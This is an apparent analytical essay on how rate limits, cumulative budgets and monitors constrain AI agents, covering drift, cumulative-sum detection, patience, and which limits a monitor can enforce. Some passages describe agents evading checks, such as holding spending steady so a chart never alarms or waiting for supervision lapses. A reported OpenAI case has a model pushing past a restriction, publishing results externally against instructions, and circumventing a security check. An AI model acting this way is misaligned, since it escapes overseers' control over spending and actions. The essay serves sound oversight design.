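A per-period cap can also limit how much an agent changes something, and those changes can slowly add up even if the agent keeps nothing. If a vending agent may raise each price by at most 1% of the previous day's price, a $2 drink can cost $75.57 after a year. If the limit is two cents a day instead, the drink can cost $9.30.

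If each step can change the state of the world by at most e, on some measure of distance, then after T steps the world can be as far as eT from where it started. Steps in random directions partly cancel out, so the distance grows roughly in proportion to √T, and 365 such steps take the world about as far as 19 steps in a straight line. But an agent that profits from higher prices has a reason to keep pushing them up.

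Australian takeover law includes a per-period cap. An investor generally can't go above 20% of the votes in a listed company without making a takeover offer. But an investor who has had at least 19% for six months is exempt if the purchase leaves the holding no more than three percentage points above its level six months earlier. Someone who reaches 20% can therefore get to 23% after six months and 50% after five years, then pass 50% with the next purchase. One argument for the exception is that large shareholders have to report their purchases, so other investors can see a creeping takeover coming and have years to respond. Britain's Takeover Code has no such exception, so an investor with between 30% and 50% who buys any more shares has to offer to buy out everyone else.

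The vending agent's owner could likewise cap the price at 20% above the starting price of $2. That stops the drift, but it also prevents the agent from responding to changes it didn't cause. If the wholesale price doubles from $1.50 to $3, the agent can charge only $2.40 and has to sell at a loss or stop selling. Ideally, the owner would set the cap relative to what the price would have been without the agent, but nobody can observe that.

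Researchers who try to limit an AI system's side effects have the same choice of baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give a system the goal

U = u − μR,

where u measures success at its task, R measures its impact and μ sets how much impact matters. R compares the world with one in which the system never started. Suppose u lies between 0 and some maximum M, and doing nothing scores at least 0 with no penalty. A system that maximises U then never chooses a plan with R above M/μ, because that plan would score less than doing nothing. This ceiling doesn't rise with the length of the run, so it works like a cumulative budget on impact.

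To calculate R, Armstrong and Levinstein describe the world by a huge number of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of R is the largest difference the system makes to the probability of any combination of their values. Armstrong and Levinstein use probabilities because small actions can have large accidental effects. They don't want serving a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits to count as high impact, even if it tips a very close election.

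This comparison requires a forecast of a world that never happens, and the forecast gets less reliable as the run gets longer. Its starting point is also awkward, since people whose system failed to start would probably try again, as Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge. The comparison can also reward a system for undoing its own good work. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna et al., 2018) gives the example of an agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so after collecting the reward, the agent can reduce its measured impact by putting the vase back on the belt.

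Their paper also shows a problem with using the starting state as the baseline. In another test, a person is about to eat sushi from the belt. The agent gets a penalty if the sushi disappears, whoever eats it, so it has a reason to stop the person from eating it.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The penalty depends on how much the action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals, in either direction. An agent that has rescued a vase no longer gains by putting it back, because the rescued vase is now part of the baseline. The baseline also includes everything else the agent has already done, so many small gains in ability can each incur a small penalty and still add up to a large gain. The penalty can also miss delayed effects. If an agent leaves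 a door open and the wind will later knock over a vase, the broken vase becomes part of what happens when the agent does nothing, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door.

An operator can limit the drift without forecasting a counterfactual world by setting a cumulative budget E on the total size of the agent's own changes. The distance between the start and the end can't exceed the length of the path between them, so the agent's changes can't take the world further than E from where it started. The disadvantage is that changes the agent later reverses also count toward the budget. A vending agent that lowers a price by ten cents every Monday and restores it every Tuesday would use up $10.40 of the budget in a year and leave the price where it was.

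### Noticing a slow build-up

Operators often set an alarm for any single period with unusually high use. This works for sudden jumps but is slow to detect a small, lasting increase. The British statistician E. S. Page proposed a better method for small increases, the cumulative-sum chart, in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954). It keeps a running total of how far each observation exceeds its normal level:

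C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + x_t − m − k).

Here x_t is the amount used in period t, m is the normal average and k is a small margin. The chart gives an alarm when C_t exceeds a threshold h. C_t falls back towards zero in ordinary periods and rises during a lasting increase in use.

Suppose the office purchasing agent normally spends an average of $60 a day, and the daily amounts vary independently around that average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10. One alarm goes off on any day above $90. The other is a cumulative-sum chart with k at $5 and h at $50. The average times to an alarm are approximately these:

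| Rise in average daily spending | Alarm above $90 in a day | Cumulative-sum chart |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 741 days | 930 days |
| $2.50 | 336 days | 140 days |
| $5 | 161 days | 38 days |
| $10 | 44 days | 10 days |
| $30 | 2 days | 3 days |

If spending rises by $5 a day, the agent spends an average of $805 extra before the daily alarm goes off, compared with $190 before the chart detects the rise. The chart also gives fewer false alarms. The daily alarm is slightly faster for a very large jump, so it makes sense to use both. The $100 daily cap would hardly ever limit spending in all but the last of these cases.

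The chart works only if m stays fixed. If the owner recalculates it every month from the latest spending, m rises along with any gradual increase, which is the same problem as the moving baseline. The calculation also assumes that spending varies at random, but an agent that wants to avoid detection can keep its spending constant. If it spends exactly $65 every day, C_t stays at zero and the agent spends an extra $1,825 a year. A plain running total with a fixed ceiling would catch this.

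In its 2026 list of risks for applications that use language models, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, gives an example of costs that build up slowly. As a conversation gets longer, the model processes more text at every turn. According to OWASP figures quoted by SC Media, the cost rises from about $0.001 for the first turn to about $0.50 for the hundredth. Every turn stays within its own limit, yet many long or simultaneous sessions together cost hundreds of dollars. If the cost rises by the same amount each turn, one session of a hundred turns costs about $25, and a dozen cost $300. A cap on the number of turns per hour would also miss the increase, because the hundredth turn costs 500 times as much as the first but counts the same toward the cap.

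SC Media also describes a simulation by the security company Forcepoint, in which a poisoned source kept suggesting new topics to a research agent. Each tool call cost two cents, so no per-call limit would have stopped the agent. It made 500 calls for $10 and stopped only because the demonstration had a cap. A second agent made one call under a call budget, a limit on how deeply it could follow one topic into another, and an automatic cut-off for runaway tasks.

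One response to slow build-up is a second cap with a longer period. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers, in addition to limits that reset every five hours. It said that some people were running its coding agent continuously, and it expected the change to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. A week contains 33.6 five-hour windows. Someone who works eight hours a day from Monday to Friday might use ten of them, while an agent that runs continuously can use them all. If the weekly cap were equal to 15 full windows, the worker would stay under it, but the agent's long-run rate would fall by more than half. The weekly allowance still renews, so the agent could use the equivalent of 780 full windows every year.

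## How far time can replace resources

A rate limit slows an agent down, so how much it prevents depends on how much the agent can achieve by waiting. Waiting is nearly as good as having more money or computing power for some purposes, but useless for others.

### Searching under a guess limit

Suppose a six-digit code protects an account and an agent may guess 120 times a day. If the code never changes and the agent never repeats a guess, it needs about 500,000 guesses on average, which take 11.4 years, and it is certain to succeed within 22.8 years, the time needed to try all million codes. With 1,200 guesses a day, the average would be 1.1 years, so an agent with a tenth of the allowance can make up for it by waiting ten times as long. Under a lifetime cap of 100 guesses, waiting longer cannot raise the chance of success above 100 in a million, or 0.01%.

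NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), a US government standard for logging in, sets a cap of this size. After 100 failed attempts in a row, the system must disable the authenticator (the app or device that produces the codes) until the owner registers it again. NIST chose the number to balance the chance of a lucky guess (its example is a six-digit code) against the trouble of recovering locked accounts.

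But NIST also recommends resetting the count after a successful login, so this isn't quite a lifetime cap. If the owner logs in every day, an attacker can make 99 wrong guesses between logins, and the cap becomes a rate limit of 99 a day. The chance that somebody guesses a code is then about 3.5% over one year and 30% over ten.

Changing a code after every guess protects it much less than making it longer. At 120 guesses a day, an agent can make 438,000 guesses in ten years. If a six-digit code stays the same, each wrong guess rules out one possibility, and the agent's chance of success is 43.8%. If the system draws a new code before every guess, the agent learns nothing from its failures, but its chance is still 35.5%. Each extra digit multiplies the number of possible codes by ten, so finding a fixed ten-digit code at the same rate would take about 114,000 years on average.

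For fingerprints and faces, NIST requires both a delay between attempts and a limit on total failures. After five failures in a row, the system must impose a wait of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, and after 50 it must stop accepting biometrics. (These limits rise to 10 and 100 if the system can detect fakes.) NIST allows such a system to accept the wrong person once in 10,000 comparisons, so 50 attempts give an impostor about a 0.5% chance of being accepted, if the attempts are independent. With the delay alone, an impostor could make 2,880 attempts in the first day, and the chance would reach 25%.

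### Waiting for an opening

An agent can also wait for a moment when what it wants is cheap or easy to get. Suppose a supplier holds a clearance sale once every two years on average, at unpredictable times. If sales occur at a constant average rate λ, the chance of at least one within t years is

1 − e^(−λt).

With λ at 0.5 a year, this comes to 39% in one year, 63% in two, 92% in five and 99.3% in ten. The same calculation applies to lapses in supervision, which an overseer has to treat as small risks repeated many times.

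An agent spends almost nothing while watching for a sale, so neither a rate limit nor a cumulative budget prevents the wait, but both limit what it can do once the sale begins. Under its $100 daily cap, the office purchasing agent can spend at most $300 in a two-day sale. An agent with a $3,000 budget can save all of it for those two days. A rate limit therefore protects less well than a budget against a long search, but better against well-timed use. It loses this advantage if unused allowance rolls over without limit.

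The gains from waiting for a better price get smaller over time. If the price each day is equally likely to be anything between $1 and $2, the lowest price in n days averages 1 + 1/(n + 1) dollars. That is $1.50 for one day, $1.10 for nine and $1.01 for 99.

### Slower machines and falling prices

A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations and computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. Running at full capacity, a cluster at that threshold would take 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations. A cluster a tenth as large would take 116 days and produce the same result. A company could therefore avoid reporting a cluster by building the smaller one, but it still had to report any model it trained there with more than 10^26 operations.

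In practice, training runs below theoretical capacity. At 40% of capacity, the two training times would be 29 and 289 days. A slower cluster also needs enough memory to hold the model, and running it for longer doesn't add memory.

If computing keeps getting cheaper, an agent may finish earlier by starting later. Suppose a fixed sum buys a machine that would take ten years to do a job, and the speed that the same sum buys doubles every two years. An agent that waits 3.6 years can buy a machine 3.5 times as fast and finish the job in another 2.9 years, for a total of 6.5 years instead of ten.

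How quickly AI gets cheaper depends on the benchmark and the score to be matched. Epoch AI, a research institute, measured the price of matching earlier models' scores on six benchmarks between April 2023 and March 2025. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and for other scores the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The fastest falls were the most recent, and Epoch AI doubted that they would last.

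Later work gives reasons for caution. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of running a whole benchmark at a given level of performance. This cost also fell very fast, but they point out that much of the progress in top scores came from using more expensive models. They also cite an estimate that the expected cost of one correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on the MATH 500 mathematics problems, but only 3.23-fold a year on the harder AIME 2024 set.

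Du (2026) tracked the price per token, the unit of text by which providers charge, in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*. The price halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. Prices for flagship models showed no clear downward trend, because those that reason at length before answering cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that don't.

The last column below shows how long an agent with $3,000 would have to wait to afford a job that costs $120,000 today, if each trend continued.

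| What got cheaper | Speed of the fall | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's score on science questions (Epoch AI) | 40-fold a year | 1 year |
| A correct answer on MATH 500 | 24.5-fold a year | 1.2 years |
| A correct answer on AIME 2024 | 3.23-fold a year | 3.1 years |
| A token from an economy model (Du) | Halves every 1.10 years | 5.9 years |
| A token from a mid-priced model (Du) | Halves every 1.55 years | 8.2 years |
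| A token from a flagship model (Du) | No clear trend | Unknown |

Waiting is a good substitute for money when somebody can already do the job at a high price. Waiting helps an agent much less if it needs the newest models, at least until cheaper models match them.

A limit in dollars also gets looser as token prices fall, without anyone changing it. If prices kept falling at the mid-priced rate, $3,000 left unspent for ten years would buy as many tokens as $263,000 buys today. An agent that spent $100 a day over those ten years would spend $365,000 on tokens that would cost about $7.1 million at today's prices. The trend can't be counted on to stay steady for that long, but even two years at that rate would more than double what a dollar buys. A limit in tokens avoids this problem, though newer models may do more with each token.

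### Bargaining and saving

Patience can also get an agent a better deal. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out how much patience helps when two parties take turns proposing how to divide a gain. Each round of delay multiplies the value the first party places on its share by a fraction δ₁, and the value the second party places on its share by a fraction δ₂. A more patient party has a δ closer to 1.

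Let x be the share the first party gets when it makes the offer, and y the share the second party gets when it does. The second party accepts anything at least as good as waiting a round to make its own offer, so the first party leaves it exactly δ₂y. Therefore 1 − x = δ₂y, and by the same reasoning 1 − y = δ₁x. Solving these gives

x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

Suppose the office purchasing agent and a supplier are bargaining over a gain of $1,000. If both have a discount factor δ of 0.9 and the agent makes the first offer, the agent gets $526. If the agent's δ is 0.99 instead, it gets $917, and it would still get $908 if the supplier went first. The extra $391 comes entirely from the agent's greater patience. A spending limit doesn't restrict patience, because patience doesn't count as spending.

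The formula assumes that both parties reason perfectly, know each other's patience and can keep making offers forever. If there is a final round, whoever makes the last offer can demand nearly everything, no matter how impatient they are. A supplier also won't accept $83 if it could earn more by selling to someone else.

Over a whole economy, patience could matter even more. The mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that if people discount the future at different rates, the most patient will end up with all the capital and the rest will live at subsistence level. The economist Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980. In his model, households earn wages and interest, and capital earns less as it becomes more plentiful. A household that discounts the future at 5% a year stops adding to its savings once the interest rate falls to 5%, while one that discounts it at 3% keeps saving.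 In the long-run steady state, the interest rate is 3%. At that rate, the impatient household would rather spend than save, so it has spent all its capital and lives on its wages.

In Becker's model, households live forever, never change their discount rates, foresee prices perfectly and can't borrow against future wages. Becker describes where the economy can settle, but not how long it takes to get there. A simple case suggests it could take a very long time. If two savers start with equal wealth, earn no wages and each year spend a share of their wealth equal to their discount rates of 3% and 5%, the ratio of the more patient saver's wealth to the other's grows by 2% a year. That ratio doubles in 35 years and takes 230 years to reach 100 to one. An agent that spends nothing on itself would double its wealth relative to the 5% saver's every 14 years. The patient party can pull ahead like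 this only if it keeps what it gains, as with reinvested returns, so a cap on holdings prevents it.

### What agents do with more tokens

Extra time helps an AI agent only if the agent can use it productively. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has examined this by varying how many tokens an agent may use on a task.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five sets of difficult tasks. Each model attempted each task ten times and could submit many answers per attempt. In five attempts, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, or a score on the medical tasks. In the other five, it received only confirmation that the answer was saved. When a model's context grew past 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier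 part with a summary and continued.

| Tasks | Usual token budget | Extended budget | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
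| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only twelve problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the usual budgets were already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on these benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

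About 8% of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more. AISI also estimated the best models' time horizon, using 80% success instead of METR's 50%. This horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million, a sevenfold increase for twenty times the tokens. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours.

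AISI varied tokens, not days, but under a rate limit an agent gets more tokens by waiting. With a cap of 2.5 million a day, it can reach 50 million on the twentieth day, whereas a cumulative budget of 2.5 million would have limited it to tasks of about two hours. If it saves its work each night, it should be able to do roughly what an agent with all 50 million at once could do. The experiments support this comparison because their agents were already continuing from condensed notes. However, many real tasks change while the agent works on them, unlike AISI's.

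An agent that forgets everything each night is much like someone making many short attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones using the same total number of tokens, and counted the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short attempts scored 61%, against 42% for the long one. On SWE-Bench Pro they overtook the long attempt only when the total reached 23 to 30 million tokens, and on FrontierMath at 9 to 10 million. Newer models gained less from separate attempts than older ones. On long technical work, a session limit is therefore a real restriction if the agent loses its notes between sessions, but little more than a delay if it keeps them.

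Feedback also made repeated answers more useful. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each one was right, and 9.3 points when it wasn't. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, at least 92% of unsolved attempts ended with tokens left because the model kept giving essentially the same answer, so more time wouldn't have helped those attempts much.

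### Persistence in a long-running model

Outside such tests, an agent may use the extra time for things its user didn't want. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had earlier disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Previous models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it worked for an hour until it got past a restriction that earlier models had failed to overcome. It then followed the task's public instructions and published its results outside the company, although it had been told to post them only internally. In another case it got round a security check through steps that could each look acceptable on their own.

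A limit on attempts would have to be very tight to matter here. If there had been 60 attempts in that hour, a cap of five a day would have delayed success until the twelfth day, while a cap of 20 in total might have prevented it.

OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions and can stop them. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so an agent can break a rule late in a run because it has lost track of the rule. OpenAI trained the models further to address this.

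This is a company's own account of a few cases. It shows that persistence can succeed where a single attempt fails. It doesn't give the number of runs or the hourly rate of such behaviour, so an operator can't use it to estimate how much more dangerous a month-long run is than a day-long one.

### Where patience runs out

Waiting works only while the agent, its goal and the opportunity all last. The simplest limit is a fixed deadline. With a deadline of one year, the agent with 120 guesses a day has a 4.4% chance of finding the code, and the agent waiting for a clearance sale has a 39% chance of seeing one.

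Opportunities also become rarer when people remove them. If the sales start at one every two years but their rate halves each year, even an agent that waits forever has only a 51% chance of seeing one, whereas a constant rate would make one certain.

Often the end of the wait is itself unpredictable. If openings come at rate λ and something that ends the wait comes at rate h, the chance that an opening comes first is

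λ/(λ + h).

If competitors would take the bargain at an average rate of twice a year (h = 2) and λ is 0.5 a year, the agent has a 20% chance of getting it first, even if it can wait indefinitely.

An owner may replace the model with a newer one even sooner. The models in the AISI experiments include three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, which came on average four months apart. If an owner replaced the model at that average rate and each replacement ended the wait, h would be 3 and the chance would be 14%. But if the owner keeps the agent's goal, files and permissions, the new model can continue the wait, perhaps with more skill.

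Discounting follows the same formula. A prize that arrives at rate λ is worth λ/(λ + ρ) of its full value to an agent that discounts the future at a continuous rate ρ. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the chance of a clearance sale keeps 91% of its value. At 300% a year, it keeps 14%, the same as for an agent that doesn't discount but expects to be replaced in four months. A short expected life makes long waits less attractive, but it also gives the agent a reason to use its allowance early. An operator who relies on frequent replacement should therefore still limit how fast the agent can use its allowance.

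### Whether present systems are patient

Researchers have tested language models' time preferences mainly by asking them to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) found that GPT's choices implied a discount rate of about 170% to 220% a year, so that a dollar a year away was worth 31 to 37 cents. The model was more patient in languages that mark the future tense weakly. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), all the models tested discounted the future more strongly than people do.

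Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found instead that language models were more patient than people. They used a standard formula in which a sum x after a delay of d days is worth x/(1 + kd). For people, k was about 0.013, so a sum loses half its value in about 77 days. For the language models, k was below 0.005, so the same loss takes more than 200 days. But the preference was unstable. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, a small one became less patient and a somewhat larger one became more patient.

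The paper also tested whether models take a deadline into account by offering them a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. With a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The small model that the paper studies most closely still chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only some leading commercial ones chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

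Prompts can also change the preference. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that models designed for reasoning chose later rewards when the prompt emphasised the future. *EconEvals* (2025) includes a useful check that gives the model an interest rate to follow, so that researchers can distinguish a preference for early money from bad arithmetic. However, it asks the model to choose on behalf of a user, and advice about someone else's $100 may reveal little about what an agent does with a daily allowance and a goal of its own.

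Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, instead bases his argument on how models are trained. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to get higher scores over an episode of work. Speaking for himself in an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah said companies won't train on year-long episodes, but perhaps on episodes of "a week or a month at most". His default prediction is that a badly trained model will seek a high score at the end of such an episode, cheating if necessary. An ambition to gain power over the world would require a much longer horizon. He accepts that no argument rules out habits learned on short tasks carrying over to long ones, but he doesn't expect it by default.

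Shah's argument depends on the length of training episodes, which companies can increase and needn't publish. Wiblin's summary of the interview gives "a week at most" for now, while the transcript allows for a month. OpenAI describes models whose actions may unfold over hours, days or even weeks, which seems at odds with the one-week limit. This doesn't refute Shah, because OpenAI was describing how long its models act in use and gives no length for its training episodes.

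Even an agent that could plan only a month ahead could get around many limits. Over 30 days, it could save up 30 daily allowances under unlimited rollover, or use 75 million tokens at 2.5 million a day. An agent can also pursue a goal for longer than its model can plan. If a scheduler restarts it every morning with the same goal and the previous day's notes, it will have tried 3,650 times after ten years, even if no model it used ever planned beyond the end of the day.

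## Stating a limit for a run with no fixed end

An agent that a scheduler restarts every morning may have no fixed end date, so its owner can't wait until the run is over to total its spending. The owner needs a limit that someone can check while the agent is still running. Some limits that sound reasonable, such as one on average spending over the whole run, can't be checked until the run ends.

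### Four requirements on a sequence of costs

Let c_1, c_2, c_3 and so on be the amounts the agent uses at each step, none of them below zero, and let U(n) be the total after n steps. The sequence never ends. If the agent stops, its later costs are all zero. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat programs that finish in the same way, by repeating the final state for ever. An owner might require any of the following:

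- Total: U(n) ≤ B for every n.
- Window: the costs of any w steps in a row add up to at most R.
- Long-run average: for any margin ε above zero, however small, U(n)/n stays below r + ε from some step onwards.
- Stopping: after some step, the agent does nothing more.

Alpern and Schneider define two kinds of requirement. A requirement is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can comply. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that complies.

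The total and window requirements are safety properties. Costs are never negative, so nothing the agent does later can bring U(n) back down once it exceeds B, or a window's total once it exceeds R.

The long-run average is a liveness property. Suppose r is $100 a day and the agent spends $1 million on the first day. If it spends exactly $100 on every later day, its average after n days is 100 + 999,900/n dollars. The average is still about $200 after 27 years, but it approaches $100, so the run complies. The agent never has to make up for the million by spending less. The excess can even grow forever. An agent whose total is 100n + 1,000√n dollars has overspent by $100,000 after 10,000 days, but it also complies because its average excess per day shrinks towards zero.

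A finite record can't show that the agent meets the average either, because the agent could start spending $200 a day tomorrow and never stop. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a server's average response time. No finite observation of the server can refute a claim that its long-run average is at least, or at most, some value.

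The requirement that an agent eventually stop is also a liveness property. A finite record can't show that the requirement has been violated, because an agent that has run for ten years might stop tomorrow. A finite record can show that it has been met, but only if the agent has stopped for good and not just paused in a session that someone can resume.

### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that prevent violations, rather than only detecting them, by watching a program's steps and terminating the program when it is about to break a rule. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. The monitor sees only one run and can't see the future, so it can't allow a bad beginning on the chance that later steps will make the run acceptable, because the run might end right there. To reject a bad run at all, it also has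 to do so after finitely many steps.

| Requirement | Can a finite record show a violation? | What the monitor has to store | Can it enforce the requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total at most B | Yes | The running total | Yes |
| At most R in any w steps | Yes | The last w − 1 costs | Yes |
| Long-run average at most r | No | The running total and the number of steps, which never settle the question | No |
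| The agent eventually stops | No | Whether it has stopped | No |

Schneider notes that some safety properties need storage that grows without end, though he doesn't expect this to matter in practice. It doesn't matter for a budget, because the storage needed is small and fixed. A running total of up to $3,000, counted in cents, fits in 19 bits, and a limit over a 30-day window needs only the last 29 daily amounts.

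An owner who wants one of the two unenforceable requirements can enforce a stricter one that implies it. A token bucket guarantees the long-run average, because if U(n) ≤ b + rn at every step, the average is at most r + b/n, which approaches r. A deadline of N steps guarantees that the agent stops. But, as Schneider points out, the stricter rule also forbids runs that the original would have allowed. With b at $3,000 and r at $100 a day, an agent that needs $5,000 in its first week and nothing afterwards can't do its job, although its long-run average would be zero. The owner probably never wanted the original requirement anyway, since it would have allowed the agent to spend the million dollars on the first day.

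Monitors can also run in parallel, and together they enforce every rule that any one of them enforces. An owner can therefore add a cumulative budget to an existing rate limit without redesigning either.

Schneider's result assumes that the monitor sees every relevant step, that the program can't tamper with it, and that it can stop what it forbids. For a purchasing agent, the first assumption requires finding every way the agent can spend money, including subscriptions, invoices and asking an employee to place the order. The last assumption fails more often than it seems to. If an agent rents a server for $2 an hour, its total keeps rising while it does nothing, even after the monitor halts it. The monitor must either be able to cancel the rental or count the whole cost of the contract before the agent signs.

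Schneider also points out that no monitor can enforce a rule that something must happen within a set number of seconds, because it can't stop the clock. If an agent has 24 hours to return unspent money, stopping it early only guarantees that it misses the deadline. The rule becomes enforceable if the agent must instead return the money before taking 50 more steps, since the monitor can halt it after 49. Halting it prevents a violation, but the owner still doesn't have the money.

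Discounting is another way to give an endless run a total that can be checked. Suppose each day's spending counts for 1% less than the previous day's. An agent that spends $100 a day forever would have a discounted total of $10,000. Boker and colleagues show that discounted sums are safety properties, and that an observer can work out the final value to any desired accuracy after finitely many steps. This works because spending in the distant future adds very little to the total. All the agent's spending from day 1,000 onwards adds only 44 cents, so a limit on the discounted total would barely restrain spending in later years.

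### The same words on finite and endless runs

Engineers often write requirements for runs with no fixed end in linear temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually". The logic was designed for endless runs, but people also use it on finite ones, such as those recorded in test logs, where some formulas have a different meaning.

One possible rule is that an agent's balance must always eventually return below $3,000. On an endless run, this means the balance must be below $3,000 infinitely often. A second rule is that the balance must eventually always be below $3,000, meaning that from some point on it stays there. An agent that exceeds the limit every Monday and gets back under it every Tuesday meets the first rule but breaks the second. De Giacomo and Vardi show in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013) that on a finite run both rules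 require only that the balance be below $3,000 at the last step. In a 1,000-step test, an agent could therefore hold $50,000 for 999 steps, hand it over at the last step and pass.

Some formulas don't collapse like this. "Whenever the agent borrows, it later repays" still makes sense on a finite run, where it means the agent has repaid every loan by the end. But it can give a false alarm if the test cuts off a run that would have complied. For example, an agent that borrows at step 999 and would have repaid at step 1,001 fails a test that stops at step 1,000.

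Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024), in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, avoid the confusion by separating the two parts of a requirement. The writer first states a condition on finite beginnings of a run, and then says whether it has to hold for every beginning, for some beginning, for infinitely many, or for all but finitely many. The total and window requirements apply to every beginning, and stopping needs only one. The long-run average needs, for each margin ε, all but finitely many. (Their logic can't express that average itself, because its conditions have to be ones that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check.)

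*Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) translates ordinary temporal logic into a new form. The goal is to construct a program that meets a requirement whatever its environment does, and the new form allows this to be done with simpler methods developed for finite runs. Constructing a program this way can guarantee liveness properties, which a monitor can't, but it requires control over the program's design. The owner of an agent built on a language model usually lacks that control and can only monitor the agent.

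### Checking n steps and proving an invariant

Suppose an agent gains $9 at every step and has a holding cap of $10,000. After 1,000 steps it has $9,000, so it passes a test of that length. It first breaks the cap at step 1,112, when it has $10,008.

A longer test would catch this agent but miss one that gains $8 or $1. Alpern and Schneider note that a proof of a safety property covers every step at once by using an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no step can make false. If the invariant also implies the limit, the limit holds forever.

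The obvious candidate is "the agent has at most $10,000". This is true at the start, when the agent has nothing. But if the agent has more than $9,991, the next step makes the statement false, so the proof fails. Attempting the proof takes a minute and reveals a problem that 1,000 steps of testing missed. It also suggests the repair, which is to have a monitor refuse any gain that would take the balance above $10,000. With that rule, no step can make the statement false, so the proof works for any number of steps and any size of gain.

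An agent may stay within the limit even when the proof fails. Suppose the agent has no such monitor but returns all its money whenever it has exactly $9,999. Starting from zero, its balance rises $9 at a time to $9,999 and then returns to zero, so it never breaks the limit. The limit alone still isn't an invariant, because an agent with $9,995 would go to $10,004. The proof needs the stronger statement that the balance is a multiple of nine and at most $9,999. That statement stops holding if a customer leaves a $5 tip on the first day, and the balance then skips $9,999 and keeps rising. If a monitor enforces the limit, the limit itself is an invariant and doesn't depend on such details.

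A finite test can sometimes prove as much as an invariant. If the agent follows a fixed rule that depends only on its balance, then once a balance recurs, everything after it repeats too, and the tester has seen every balance the agent will reach. The agent that returns its money at $9,999, for example, is back at zero after 1,112 steps. This method doesn't work for an agent that writes notes to itself, because it practically never returns to exactly the same state. The tester can still record the balance along with whether the agent passed. A balance of $9,000 after 1,000 steps of steady growth is a clear warning that the cap will fail around step 1,111.

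### A fixed total and endless service

An owner may want the agent to spend at most B in total and also to go on doing useful work for ever. If every useful action costs at least e, where e is above zero, the owner can't have both. After n useful actions, the agent has spent at least ne. Since it can't spend more than B, ne ≤ B, and therefore

n ≤ B/e.

If an agent has a budget of $3,000 and each action costs at least two cents, it can take at most 150,000 actions. At one action a minute, that many actions would take 104 days.

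By the same argument, an owner can use a budget to make an agent stop. Programmers prove that a program finishes by finding a quantity that falls by at least a fixed amount at each step and can't fall below zero. The unspent budget is such a quantity only if every step reduces it. An agent could otherwise loop forever on steps that use none of its budget, so an owner who relies on the budget to end a run should deduct at least a small fixed amount for every step, including those that would otherwise use nothing.

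*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) repeats a second-hand story about two research agents that asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The system had no budget or stopping condition. If the agents spent money at a steady rate, about $4,273 a day, a $3,000 budget would have stopped them after about 17 hours.

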